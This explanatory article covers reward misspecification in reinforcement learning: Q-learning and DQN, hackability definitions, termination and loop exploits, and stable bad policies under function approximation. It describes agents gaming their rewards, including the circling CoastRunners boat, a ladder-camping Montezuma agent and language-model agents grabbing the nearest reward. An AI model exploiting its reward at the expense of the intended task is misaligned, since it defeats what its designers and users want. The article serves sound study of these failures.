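# Reward misspecification and stable pathological policies in deep reinforcement learning

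## Background: value-based agents, proxy rewards and what it means for a policy to be stable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal, called the reward. Designers write the reward, or train a model to produce it, and hope that the behaviour that collects the most reward is the behaviour they intended, but sometimes it is not. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) cite the example of a racing-game boat that spins in circles collecting power-ups and ignores the track.

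A boat may circle instead of racing for either of two reasons. Circling may be the optimal policy under the reward, or racing may earn more reward but the learning algorithm got stuck on circling before discovering that. The two cases are easy to confuse because the behavior looks the same, but they need different fixes.

### States, actions and returns

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool built around a five-by-five maze, small enough to do the sums by hand. The agent starts in the top-left corner, and the goal is in the bottom-right. The state is the cell the agent occupies, and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +10, falling into either of two pits gives −10, and any other step gives −0.1. The goal and the pits end the episode, which is one run from start to finish. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability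 for each action, to every state.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over the episode with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The shortest path to the goal takes eight steps. The first seven each give a reward of −0.1 and the last gives 10, so the undiscounted return is 9.3. With γ = 0.95, the goal reward falls to about 6.98 and the step penalties to a total of about 0.60, so the return is about 6.38. When γ was set to 0, so that only the next reward counted, Jueng's agent never solved the maze.

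### The Q-learning update

A value-based agent estimates, for each state s and action a, the return it can expect from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. These estimates are called action values, written Q(s, a). The agent does not store an explicit policy but derives one from these values. The greedy policy takes the highest-valued action in every state.

The rule for learning them follows from the definition of the return. The return from any moment is the next reward plus γ times the return from the moment after. So the best achievable values, Q∗, satisfy the Bellman equation:

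Q∗(s, a) = average of [ r + γ max Q∗(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the average runs over whatever chance the environment contains. The agent knows neither Q∗ nor the average. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, replaces the average with the single transition the agent has just observed, and the unknown Q∗ with the current estimate. That gives a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and the agent moves its old estimate a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way towards it:

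Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose an agent uses Jueng's default settings, α = 0.3 and γ = 0.95, and every estimate is zero. In the first episode it steps into the cell next to the goal, and the estimate for that step becomes 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.03. It then steps onto the goal. Nothing follows a terminal state, so the target is 10 and the estimate for this second step rises from 0 to 3. In the next episode the agent repeats the first step. The target is now −0.1 + 0.95 × 3 = 2.75, so the estimate rises to −0.03 + 0.3 × 2.78 ≈ 0.80, and the value of the goal has spread one cell back towards the start.

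The second target included another estimate, 3, which was well below the true value of 10. Updating one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, also bootstraps, but it uses the estimated value of the action the agent actually takes next rather than the highest estimated value among the available actions.

### What DQN adds

A table with one entry per state and action is unworkable for a video game, where the agent may never see the same screen twice. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the last four frames of the game as input and outputs one value for each available action. This is called function approximation. All the estimates share one set of parameters, so what the network learns from one screen carries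 over to similar screens, but also to screens where it is wrong.

The other parts of DQN exist mostly to keep the network's training steady. A replay buffer stores the agent's last million transitions, and the network trains on small random batches from it. Each transition is therefore used in many updates, and the strong correlation between consecutive frames no longer distorts them. The third reason Mnih and colleagues gave for the buffer bears most directly on stability. When an agent trains only on its current experience, its parameters determine the data it trains on next. If the best-looking action is to move left, the data come mostly from the left-hand side. They warned that such feedback loops could leave the parameters stuck in a poor local minimum or make them diverge. In these loops, each update shifts the on-policy distribution, which is how often the agent visits each state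 under its current policy. The buffer averages over many past policies, which weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it.

Bootstrapping creates a further difficulty for a network, because every update to the parameters also changes the targets. DQN addresses this by computing the targets from an older copy of the parameters. The loss function in the 2013 paper already does this, and the better-known 2015 version of DQN keeps the older copy in a separate target network that it updates only at intervals.

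Finally, the agent has to try actions it does not currently rate highly. Under ε-greedy exploration, it takes a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it at 0.1 for the remaining nine million.

### Proxy reward, intended reward and two kinds of misspecification

The proxy reward is the reward the agent trains on. The intended reward would express what the designers want, but usually nobody can write it down. Designers instead use a hand-made scoring rule or a model of human preferences, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes.

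DQN was trained with a mild example of a proxy reward. Because scores differ widely between Atari games, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. They acknowledged that the agent then could not distinguish large rewards from small ones. Ignoring discounting, ten small positive rewards are worth more than nine large ones under this proxy.

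Whether such a difference does harm depends on how it affects the ranking of policies. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite order. In their example, a robot cleans a three-room house whose owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no two policies reverse order, although some that differ in intended reward now tie. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, intended 1) outranks cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, intended 2), so the proxy and intended rewards are a hackable pair. Here, reward misspecification means a difference between proxy and intended reward that reverses the order of at least two policies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses essentially the same criterion. An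 exploiting policy is one that gains proxy return at the expense of intended return.

A proxy reward can rank some policies incorrectly and still give a good policy the highest score. For example, the attic-only proxy gives the highest score both to a robot that cleans all three rooms and to one that stops after the attic.

The fault can also lie in the environment, where a bug may let an agent bypass the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates such bugs from flawed rewards but says the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment define the task together.

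Learning theorists also use "misspecification" to mean that the available functions can't exactly represent the true action values, Q∗. Du, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation*, take the reward as given and define the misspecification error as a number ε (unrelated to the exploration rate) such that some function in the class stays within ε of Q∗ for every state and action. They show that acting greedily on such an approximation can lose an amount of reward proportional to ε times the number of steps in the episode. An agent can have either kind of misspecification, or both. Below, "misspecification" without a qualifier refers to the reward.

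### Plateaus, fixed points and attractors

On a training curve, which plots return against training time, a flat stretch can mean several things.

A slowdown in learning may be a plateau, after which learning speeds up again. *Ray Interference* (2019), a study of plateaus in deep reinforcement learning, defines them by this later speed-up, so nobody can confirm a plateau until learning speeds up again. Plateaus also occur outside reinforcement learning. According to *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020), researchers have reported them in neural networks since the 1990s.

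A fixed point is a set of value estimates that the expected update leaves unchanged. An agent that starts there stays there on average, but one that starts nearby may drift away. A fixed point is an attractor if learning converges to it from all nearby starting parameters. *Ray Interference* illustrates this with an agent that learns two tasks at once, with performance on each between 0 and 1. All four combinations of complete failure and complete success are fixed points. Failure at both tasks is unstable, and success at both is an attractor. Success at one and failure at the other is a saddle point, which learning approaches from some directions and leaves in others. Learning becomes very slow when it passes close to a saddle point, so performance plateaus.

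The existence of a good fixed point does not guarantee that Q-learning will reach it. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (2025) constructs a problem with one state and two actions in which, once exploration exceeds a threshold, a fixed point with the optimal policy exists but Q-learning cannot converge to it.

A policy is stable if further training with the same algorithm, data collection and reward does not change it. The value estimates can still change, because the greedy policy depends only on which action has the highest estimate in each state. Some learners never reach a stable policy. *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) lists policy oscillation among the known behaviours of Q-learning and SARSA with function approximation.

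### What a table guarantees

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that estimates stored in a table converge to Q∗ with probability 1, provided that rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each state and action have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, has since verified a version of this result by computer for an agent that gathers its data with a fixed policy. As the estimates converge, the greedy policy also becomes optimal, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains.

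The reason is roughly that applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any two tables of values shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. So only one table can satisfy the equation, and updates lead towards it from any starting table. In Jueng's maze, after 50,000 episodes, the greedy action was optimal in 98.5% of states on average over ten runs. The exceptions were cells far from the start that the agent rarely visited.

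These conditions require rewards to be bounded, but not to match the intended reward. If the optimal policy under the proxy is an exploit, a tabular learner that explores enough must converge to it. Training for longer or starting again will lead to the same policy, because the learner has succeeded at optimizing the proxy. Its training curve rises and levels off, as it would for a well-designed task.

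### Four ways a bad policy becomes stable

Under Watkins and Dayan's conditions, a bad policy can persist in the long run only if it is optimal under the reward. Jueng produced this case by raising the reward for a pit from −10 to +20. The optimal policy then goes to the nearest pit, with a return of 16.86, and Q-learning found it in all ten runs. However, Skalse and colleagues point out that some well-known examples of reward hacking are not optimal under their proxies, so this explanation does not cover every exploit.

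When an agent approximates values instead of storing them in a table, the approximation can make a bad policy stable even if the reward is correct. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, trace this to training, which makes the values accurate for states the current policy visits, although the choice between actions also depends on states it rarely or never visits. They give small examples in which learning settles on the worst available policy.

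Exploration may also fail to get an agent out of a bad policy, even when a better one exists under the proxy itself. Jueng produced this failure by setting the pit reward to +5. Going to the pit is then worth about 4.0 and going to the goal 6.38, yet the agent ended in a pit in all ten runs of 600 episodes. The pit is closer and ends the episode, so the agent hardly ever learns what lies beyond it. With ε at 0.3, four particular non-greedy moves in a row occur about three times in 100,000. Every move keeps some probability, so in principle the agent would eventually escape, and this is strictly a very long plateau. Jueng contrasts the case with reward misspecification. The contrast is right about the optimum, but the +5 reward is also partly misspecified, because it ranks falling into a pit above reaching the goal by a 20-step detour (worth about 2.5). Language-model agents can fail to explore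 for a different reason. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), they could read the grid from the outset and went straight for the nearest reward, and larger models did no better.

Lastly, a policy learned from a faulty reward can persist after someone corrects the reward. With a table and enough exploration, the agent eventually replaces its old value estimates. With function approximation it may not. One of Young and Sutton's examples has two fixed points, and the agent's starting policy determines which one it keeps. An agent that has just been trained on a faulty reward starts with a bad policy. In DQN, the replay buffer can make the problem worse because it stores each reward as the agent received it. Unless someone clears or relabels the buffer, training continues to use the old rewards for a while.

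## Calculating which behaviour the written reward favours

Before training, a designer can look for exploits by choosing one suspicious behaviour, calculating its return, and comparing that with the return of the intended behaviour. This comparison can expose a bad reward without requiring the best policy for the whole task, which is usually too hard to find. If the suspicious behaviour has a higher return, the intended one is not optimal, but a lower return rules out only that exploit.

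### A loop against a finish

Suppose an agent can go round a loop that pays 1 on every fourth step, for as long as it likes. It can also walk to a goal 10 steps away, which pays G once and ends the episode. Let a reward that arrives n steps from now count for γⁿ. (The return defined earlier has one factor of γ fewer, but this scales both options equally.) The loop is then worth

γ⁴ + γ⁸ + γ¹² + … = γ⁴ / (1 − γ⁴)

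and the goal is worth γ¹⁰G. Finishing is better only if

G > 1 / [γ⁶(1 − γ⁴)]

With γ = 0.95, the loop has a discounted return of 4.39 and the goal reward G is discounted to 0.599G, so G must exceed about 7.3 for the goal to be favoured. With γ = 0.99, the loop's return rises to 24.4 and the goal reward is discounted to 0.904G, so G must exceed about 27. Setting G = 10 therefore favours the intended behaviour at γ = 0.95 but the exploit at γ = 0.99.

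Raising γ increases the value of both options, but the goal gives its reward only once, so its value can never exceed G. The loop's reward repeats, so its value grows without limit as γ approaches 1, roughly as 1/(4(1 − γ)). Above γ ≈ 0.88, raising γ to give the distant goal more weight therefore increases the G needed for the goal to beat the loop. Below that value, lowering γ also increases the required G, because the loop's first reward is only 4 steps away and the goal is 10. At γ = 0.5, G would have to be about 68.

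In this example, circling for a while and then finishing earns no more than the better of the two pure options, because its return is a weighted average of theirs. With a time limit and no discounting, an agent that observes the remaining time does best to circle until it has just enough time to reach the goal, provided the goal's reward exceeds that of the two or three laps it could have completed instead. A designer who checked only whether the agent finished would miss this exploit.

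CoastRunners, the boat-racing game mentioned at the start, contains such a loop. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 percent more on average than human players. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect finishing the race when it included the game in an internal benchmark. But circling in the lagoon earned more points than was possible by completing the course normally, so the reward favoured circling over racing. It is unknown whether some other behaviour would have scored even higher. OpenAI calls the learner only an "RL agent",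 so the case is evidence about the scoring rule and not about any particular learning algorithm.

Rewarding progress can also favour loops. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 whose designers rewarded it for moving closer to a goal. The agent circled the goal at varying distances and never completed the task. If moving closer gives a reward of 1 and moving away gives 0, every round trip increases the agent's total reward. Potential-based shaping avoids this by subtracting reward when the agent moves away.

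These calculations work only for behaviour the designer can think of, in an environment whose rules the designer knows, so they will miss an unknown bug in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* points out that the usual remedy for a bug is to change the environment, whereas a faulty scoring rule calls for a new reward.

### When it pays to end the episode, or never to end it

Step penalties create a different exploit. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 and the goal, which gives a reward of G, is 10 steps away. A pit 2 steps away also ends the episode, with no additional penalty. Without discounting, the pit yields −2 and the goal yields G − 10, so the written reward favours the goal only if G exceeds 8, the total penalty for the eight extra steps. Discounting strengthens the exploit because the penalties come before the goal reward, raising the threshold to about 8.3 at γ = 0.99 and 9.6 at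 γ = 0.95.

A survival bonus has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent receives 1 on every step, including the step that reaches the goal, and nothing after the episode ends. For the first 10 steps, an agent that walks to the goal collects the same bonuses as one that stalls. The walking agent also receives G for reaching the goal, while the stalling agent continues to collect bonuses worth γ/(1 − γ). Walking to the goal therefore earns more only if G exceeds 19 at γ = 0.95 or 99 at γ = 0.99, regardless of the distance to the goal.

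| Discount factor γ | G needed to beat the loop | G needed to beat the nearby pit | G needed to beat stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 7.3 | 9.6 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 27 | 8.3 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 252 | 8.0 | 999 |

Both termination exploits arise because the end of an episode has an implicit value of zero. If every episode has the same length, adding a constant to every reward does not change the ranking of policies. If the agent can influence the length, a positive constant favours prolonging the episode and a negative one favours ending it sooner. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) warns that this bias is easy to introduce by accident, and that an agent may avoid a successful ending if rewards are always positive or seek out failure if they are always negative.

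*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, reduces the problem to three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. If every reward is +1, it should alternate, and if every reward is −1, it should leave. A learner biased towards short episodes will do well on the second task and badly on the first, so a good score on only one of them is weak evidence that the learner is responding to the reward.

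Imitation learning has the same problem when its rewards come from a classifier D, which estimates the probability that a state and action came from an expert. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an agent rewarded with log D tends to end the episode as soon as possible. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes this and the opposite survival bias, in which positive rewards encourage the agent to prolong the episode. Learning a separate reward for the terminal state removes this kind of bias, but the agent may still not distinguish success from failure when a task can end in several ways. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) instead chooses the reward's sign to suit the task, using negative rewards for a landing task, where the end of an episode generally means success.

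Step penalties are popular despite the risk because they speed up learning. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) reports an earlier result for Q-learning with all value estimates starting at zero. If only reaching the goal gives a reward, the time to learn a good policy can grow exponentially with the number of states. If every step carries a penalty, the time grows only in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, because the agent avoids actions it has already tried.

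Survival bonuses help with learning too. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then tested all three versions without the bonus. The version trained with a bonus of 1 clearly did best. With no bonus, the agent had too much trouble discovering a basic gait. With a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the other reward terms, which looks like an exploit. But the test scores alone can't establish whether staying upright was optimal under that bonus or just easy to find. The same doubt applies to the pendulum in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), where ending episodes early created a local minimum in the cost that drove the pendulum to termination. A bonus for staying alive removed that minimum.

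In *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024), the designers found a flaw in the reward by calculation and corrected it. The policy decides at each step whether to call a simulator, and each call gives a reward of −1. The policy could therefore get the maximum return, 0, by never calling the simulator and never finishing. The designers added a penalty of −(L − l) − 1 for any episode that ends without reaching the target, where L is the maximum number of calls and l is the number made so far. Every failed episode then has a return of −l − (L − l) − 1 = −L − 1, which is one less than that of the worst successful episode.

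### Hackability

Checking behaviours one at a time raises the question of whether a proxy could be safe against all of them. The answer that Skalse and colleagues give depends on which policies the agent could follow. In symbols, two rewards with returns J₁ and J₂ are hackable on a set of policies if it contains π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

and unhackable otherwise. Two kinds of unhackable pair are uninteresting: pairs that rank all policies identically, and pairs in which one reward is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. Their main result is that on the set of all stochastic policies there are no others. Any proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the intended reward is hackable.

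The cleaning robot from the previous section shows why. The proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always or never cleans a given room, but it becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random whether to clean one. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 under both rewards. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, scores 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the intended reward, so the two rewards rank these robots in opposite orders.

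A policy's return is the sum over states and actions of R(s, a) times F(s, a), the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The return is linear in these visit counts, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of visit counts and ranks policies by how far they lie along it. If two rewards define different directions, some small shift in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. Stochastic policies allow every feasible kind of small shift. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies close to the proxy's optimum, or only nearly deterministic policies, does not prevent this conflict, because small shifts are still possible within these sets.

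For finite sets of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has a non-trivial unhackable partner that isn't equivalent to it. The proof gradually rotates the reward towards one that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. Two policies must tie before their ranking reverses, and a reward that creates a tie without any reversals is unhackable with respect to the original. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem omitted: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a non-trivial return can only rise or fall, so two such rewards rank the policies either identically or in exactly opposite orders.

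A greedy policy is deterministic if a fixed rule breaks ties, and a fixed exploration rate adds only finitely many policies, so the theorem can apply to value-based agents. However, it guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the one the designer has written may still be hackable.

Skalse and colleagues were the first to criticise the definition, calling it "arguably too strict". It treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a policy with a low proxy return and a very high intended return counts against the proxy, even if training would be very unlikely to find it. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes will not stumble on a solution to climate change. They also stress that a hackable pair need not lead to any hacking. In the loop example with γ = 0.99 and G = 30, going straight to the goal has a proxy return of 27.1 and the loop has 24.4, so the proxy's optimum is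 the intended behaviour. But the pair is still hackable if the designer cares only about reaching the goal, because the loop beats a 40-step route to the goal, which has a proxy return of 20.1.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a lower true return than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

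The newer definition is closer to what people usually mean by reward hacking, but whether a policy counts as hacking depends on the base policy it is compared with. If the true reward is for finishing the race, the circling boat does worse than human players but no worse than a boat that drifts about and never finishes. Hackability doesn't depend on a base policy, but almost every realistic proxy is hackable. Neither definition removes the need to calculate which policy earns the highest written reward.

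### When the reward treats a means as an end

Some errors in a reward are much more dangerous than others of the same size. Designers can easily make one such error by rewarding a state because it leads to something good. Marklund and colleagues call this conflating reward with value, where value is the reward the agent can expect to earn later.

The example has three states. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the instrumental goal, and a large amount M in the terminal goal. In each state the agent can move or stay. Moving takes it out of the common state only with a small probability p, so it usually spends a long time there. From the instrumental goal, moving leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step. The best policy is to always move, and the worst is to move to the instrumental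 goal and stay there, which yields −1 per step forever.

With M = 100 and p = 0.01, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 99, so the best policy averages 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy rewards getting close by giving 5 at the instrumental goal instead of −1. Under the proxy, staying there earns 5 per step, while completing the cycle averages (5 + 100)/102, or about 1.03. The optimal policy under the proxy is therefore to stay, which is the worst possible policy under the intended reward. Any proxy reward above about 0.99 at the instrumental goal has the same effect.

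To define the degree of the error, Marklund and colleagues write the proxy, up to shifting and rescaling, as a mixture

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

where the value of a state is the total by which future rewards are expected to exceed the best average. With the numbers above, the failure occurs once β exceeds about 0.02. Their theorem says that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the optimal policy under the proxy stays at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and p small enough.

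How often an agent can visit a state matters as much as the size of the reward error there. Raising the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to 1 is a slight change compared with the 100 at the terminal goal, but a large one compared with 0.97, the highest average reward per step that any policy could earn before the change. The agent can collect the 100 only about once in 102 steps, but it can collect the erroneous 1 on every step.

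Marklund and colleagues identify conditions that follow the same logic. The environment must have a state with a high reward that the agent cannot visit often, and another with a high value but a reward well below average that the agent can visit often. They prove the theorem only for the three-state example and expect real learned rewards to fit their mixture formula only loosely.

Designers can make this error when they reward subgoals, but reward learning can also produce it. A common method shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour and fits a reward function on the assumption that people choose the clip with more reward. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot looking for treasure. Under this assumption, people would be indifferent between two clips in which the robot does not reach the treasure, but they will probably prefer the clip in which it is heading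 towards the treasure. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps by reward plus future value, then with enough data the method learns the value function, up to a constant. In the three-state example with p = 0.01, the resulting proxy makes staying at the instrumental goal optimal for any M above about 1.01.

A real case occurred in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent must use a ladder to get the key it needs to complete the level. In 2018, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent could stay there indefinitely, whereas completing the level ended the game. This fits both conditions, though nobody measured β for that reward.

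Rewarding good actions is less risky in principle than rewarding good states. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and others that uses the advantage as the reward. The advantage is the value of an action minus the value of the best action in the same state. An optimal action therefore earns 0 and any other action earns less, so the agent gains nothing by lingering. But agents in the Knox experiments did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

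### Why the optimal policy can jump

In the loop example with γ = 0.99, the threshold for G is 26.96. Raising G from 26.9 to 27.0 changes the optimal policy from circling forever to going straight to the goal, even though the best achievable proxy return rises by only 0.04, from 24.38 to 24.42.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses this in general. If no reward changes by more than d, no optimal action value changes by more than d/(1 − γ), so the values vary continuously with the reward. The greedy policy can still change abruptly, because when two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one the only optimal action. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a minimal example, in which the reward is c times the agent's position x. The best direction is right when c is positive and left when c is negative, so a small change in c affects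 it only when c is at or near zero.

When one action is strictly better than the others, sufficiently small reward errors do not change the policy. Another action can overtake it only if the reward changes by at least (1 − γ)/2 times the gap between their values. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* reports such gaps for a corridor with the goal at the far end and γ = 0.95. With a reward of 1 only at the goal, the gap is about 0.0024, so only reward errors below 0.00006 are certain to leave the policy unchanged. With a penalty of 1 per step, the gap is about 0.0485, which allows errors up to 0.0012. The step penalty makes the intended policy more robust here, but it would also create an incentive to quit if the corridor had another exit.

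If the proxy differs from the intended reward by at most d everywhere, the policy that is optimal under the proxy loses at most 2d/(1 − γ) of intended return, even if its behaviour has changed abruptly and looks strange. But Laidlaw and colleagues find that in many realistic cases the two rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. The bound is then useless, and a small adjustment to the proxy can change the optimal policy from one that avoids those states to one that seeks them out.

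Xu proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random, removes the discontinuity. The optimal policy then spreads its probability over actions according to their values. If no reward changes by more than d, the action probabilities in any state shift by at most d/(2α(1 − γ)) in total variation, where α is the weight on the bonus. The policy can still be very sensitive to the reward. With γ = 0.99 and α = 1, the bound allows a change of 0.001 to shift the probabilities by up to 0.05, and it sets no limit on the shift for changes of 0.02 or more. The agent also gives up some reward by acting more randomly. Standard Q-learning and DQN have no such bonus, and their greedy policies can switch abruptly when one action's estimated value overtakes another's.

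## How approximate values can make a bad policy stable

Young and Sutton give examples of bad policies that are stable under a correct reward. The examples come from three tasks with five states each, small enough to check every number by hand.

### Two paths and three parameters

In all three tasks, the agent starts in state A and makes only one choice that matters. Going left takes it through B and then D, and going right takes it through C and then E. Either way, the episode ends after three steps, and there is no discounting. Going right earns 2 in total and going left earns 0. The tasks differ only in when the rewards arrive along each path.

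The agent estimates the value of each state, which is the expected return from that state onward. State A has its own parameter, but B and E share one, and so do C and D. Updating the estimate for E therefore also changes the estimate for B, which lies on the other path. Sharing parameters in this way is called state aggregation, a simple kind of linear function approximation.

The learning algorithm is approximate policy iteration, which alternates between two steps. In the first, the agent fits its estimates to the true values of its current policy by minimising

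Σ μ(s) [v̂(s) − v(s)]²

Here v(s) is the true value of state s under the policy, v̂(s) is the estimate, and μ(s) is the on-policy distribution. A state that the policy never visits has μ(s) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. In the second step, the agent looks one move ahead from each state, adds the reward for each move to the estimated value of the state it leads to, and adopts the move with the highest total. It then fits the values of the new policy and repeats the process until nothing changes.

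Combining these steps causes the problem. To choose a move at A, the agent has to compare its estimates for B and C. But an agent that always goes left never visits C, so its estimate for C is only a by-product of the fit to D.

Let p be the probability of going right. The agent passes through C and E in a fraction p of episodes and through B and D in the rest, so the best-fitting shared values are weighted averages:

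estimate for B and E = p v(E) + (1 − p) v(B)

estimate for C and D = p v(C) + (1 − p) v(D)

The first move earns no reward in either direction, so the agent goes left if the upper number is larger and right if the lower one is.

| Task | Rewards going left | Rewards going right | Estimate for left (B, E) | Estimate for right (C, D) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | 0, −1, 1 | 0, −1, 3 | 3p | 1 + p | Switches forever |
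| Two-policy | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 3, −1 | −p | 3p − 1 | Left if p ≤ 1/4, otherwise right |
| Worst-case | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 3 | 3p | 3p − 1 | Always left |

### Three outcomes

In the oscillating task, the true values of B, C, D and E are 0, 2, 1 and 3. An agent that always goes left learns the correct values of B and D, 0 and 1. C also gets D's value of 1, so right looks better and the agent switches. It then learns the correct values of C and E, 2 and 3, but B also gets E's value of 3, so left looks better and the agent switches back.

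Geoffrey Gordon observed this kind of cycling in SARSA in 1996. He later proved that a version of SARSA that keeps its policy fixed during each episode converges to a bounded region, a result that *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) describes. But a bounded region can contain bad policies. In the oscillating task the agent spends every other round on the worse policy, so it averages 1 when it could earn 2. (*Does DQN Learn?* (2022) studies such switching with differential inclusions, equations that let the direction of learning jump where the greedy policy changes.)

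In the two-policy task, D and E are both worth −1. An agent that always goes left estimates B at 0 and C, by way of D, at −1, so it keeps going left. An agent that always goes right estimates C at 2 and B, by way of E, at −1, so it keeps going right. Each policy produces the estimates that support it, so the starting policy determines which one persists, even if the agent learned that policy from a faulty reward that has since been corrected. An agent that starts with p = 0.2 goes right in one episode out of five and earns 2 each time, but it still stops going right because the fitted values are −0.2 for left and −0.4 for right.

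In the worst-case task, D is worth −1 and E is worth 3. An agent that always goes left estimates B at 0 and C at −1, so it keeps going left. An agent that always goes right estimates B at 3 and C at 2, so it switches to left. Left looks better by exactly 1 for every value of p, so a single round of fitting and improvement moves the agent to the worse policy from any starting policy, including the best one.

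The reward is correct in all three tasks. The approximator can represent the best policy, since some setting of the three parameters makes right look better. It can also fit that policy's values without error, because the policy visits only A, C and E, and each has a different parameter. The agent's prediction error on the states it visits is zero under either policy, so measuring it would not reveal the problem.

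The reward on the second step of each path decides the outcome. When the agent goes right, it compares the value of C with the value of B, which is set by E because the two share a parameter. It therefore keeps going right only if C is worth more than E, which requires a positive reward on the step from C to E. The same holds for B and D on the left. If neither second step gives a positive reward, the agent oscillates. If both do, both policies are stable. If only the left one does, the agent always ends up going left, and if only the right one does, approximate policy iteration finds the best policy from any start. This rule is specific to this way of sharing parameters, and a different sharing would go wrong for different orders of reward.

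The loss can also be arbitrarily large. If C is worth 100 and E is worth 101 in the worst-case task, left still looks better by exactly 1 for every p, but the agent gives up 100 instead of 2.

### What does not fix it

The error enters when the agent applies its fitted parameters to a state it hasn't visited. The targets it fits are correct, because approximate policy iteration as described here uses the true values of the agent's policy. Fitting complete observed returns instead would give the same result. Bootstrapping can spread errors from one estimate to others, but adding it here makes little difference. Young and Sutton prove that approximate value iteration, which bootstraps, has the same fixed points as approximate policy iteration on these tasks. Their proof requires a linear approximator and, for each deterministic policy, a unique parameter setting that exactly fits the values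 of the states that policy visits.

More exploration doesn't help in the worst-case task. Even at p = 1/2, when the agent takes both paths equally often, the fitted values are still 1.5 for left and 0.5 for right. In the two-policy task, a lot of exploration can help. An ε-greedy agent that prefers left goes right with probability ε/2, so ε has to exceed 1/2 before the agent switches to preferring right.

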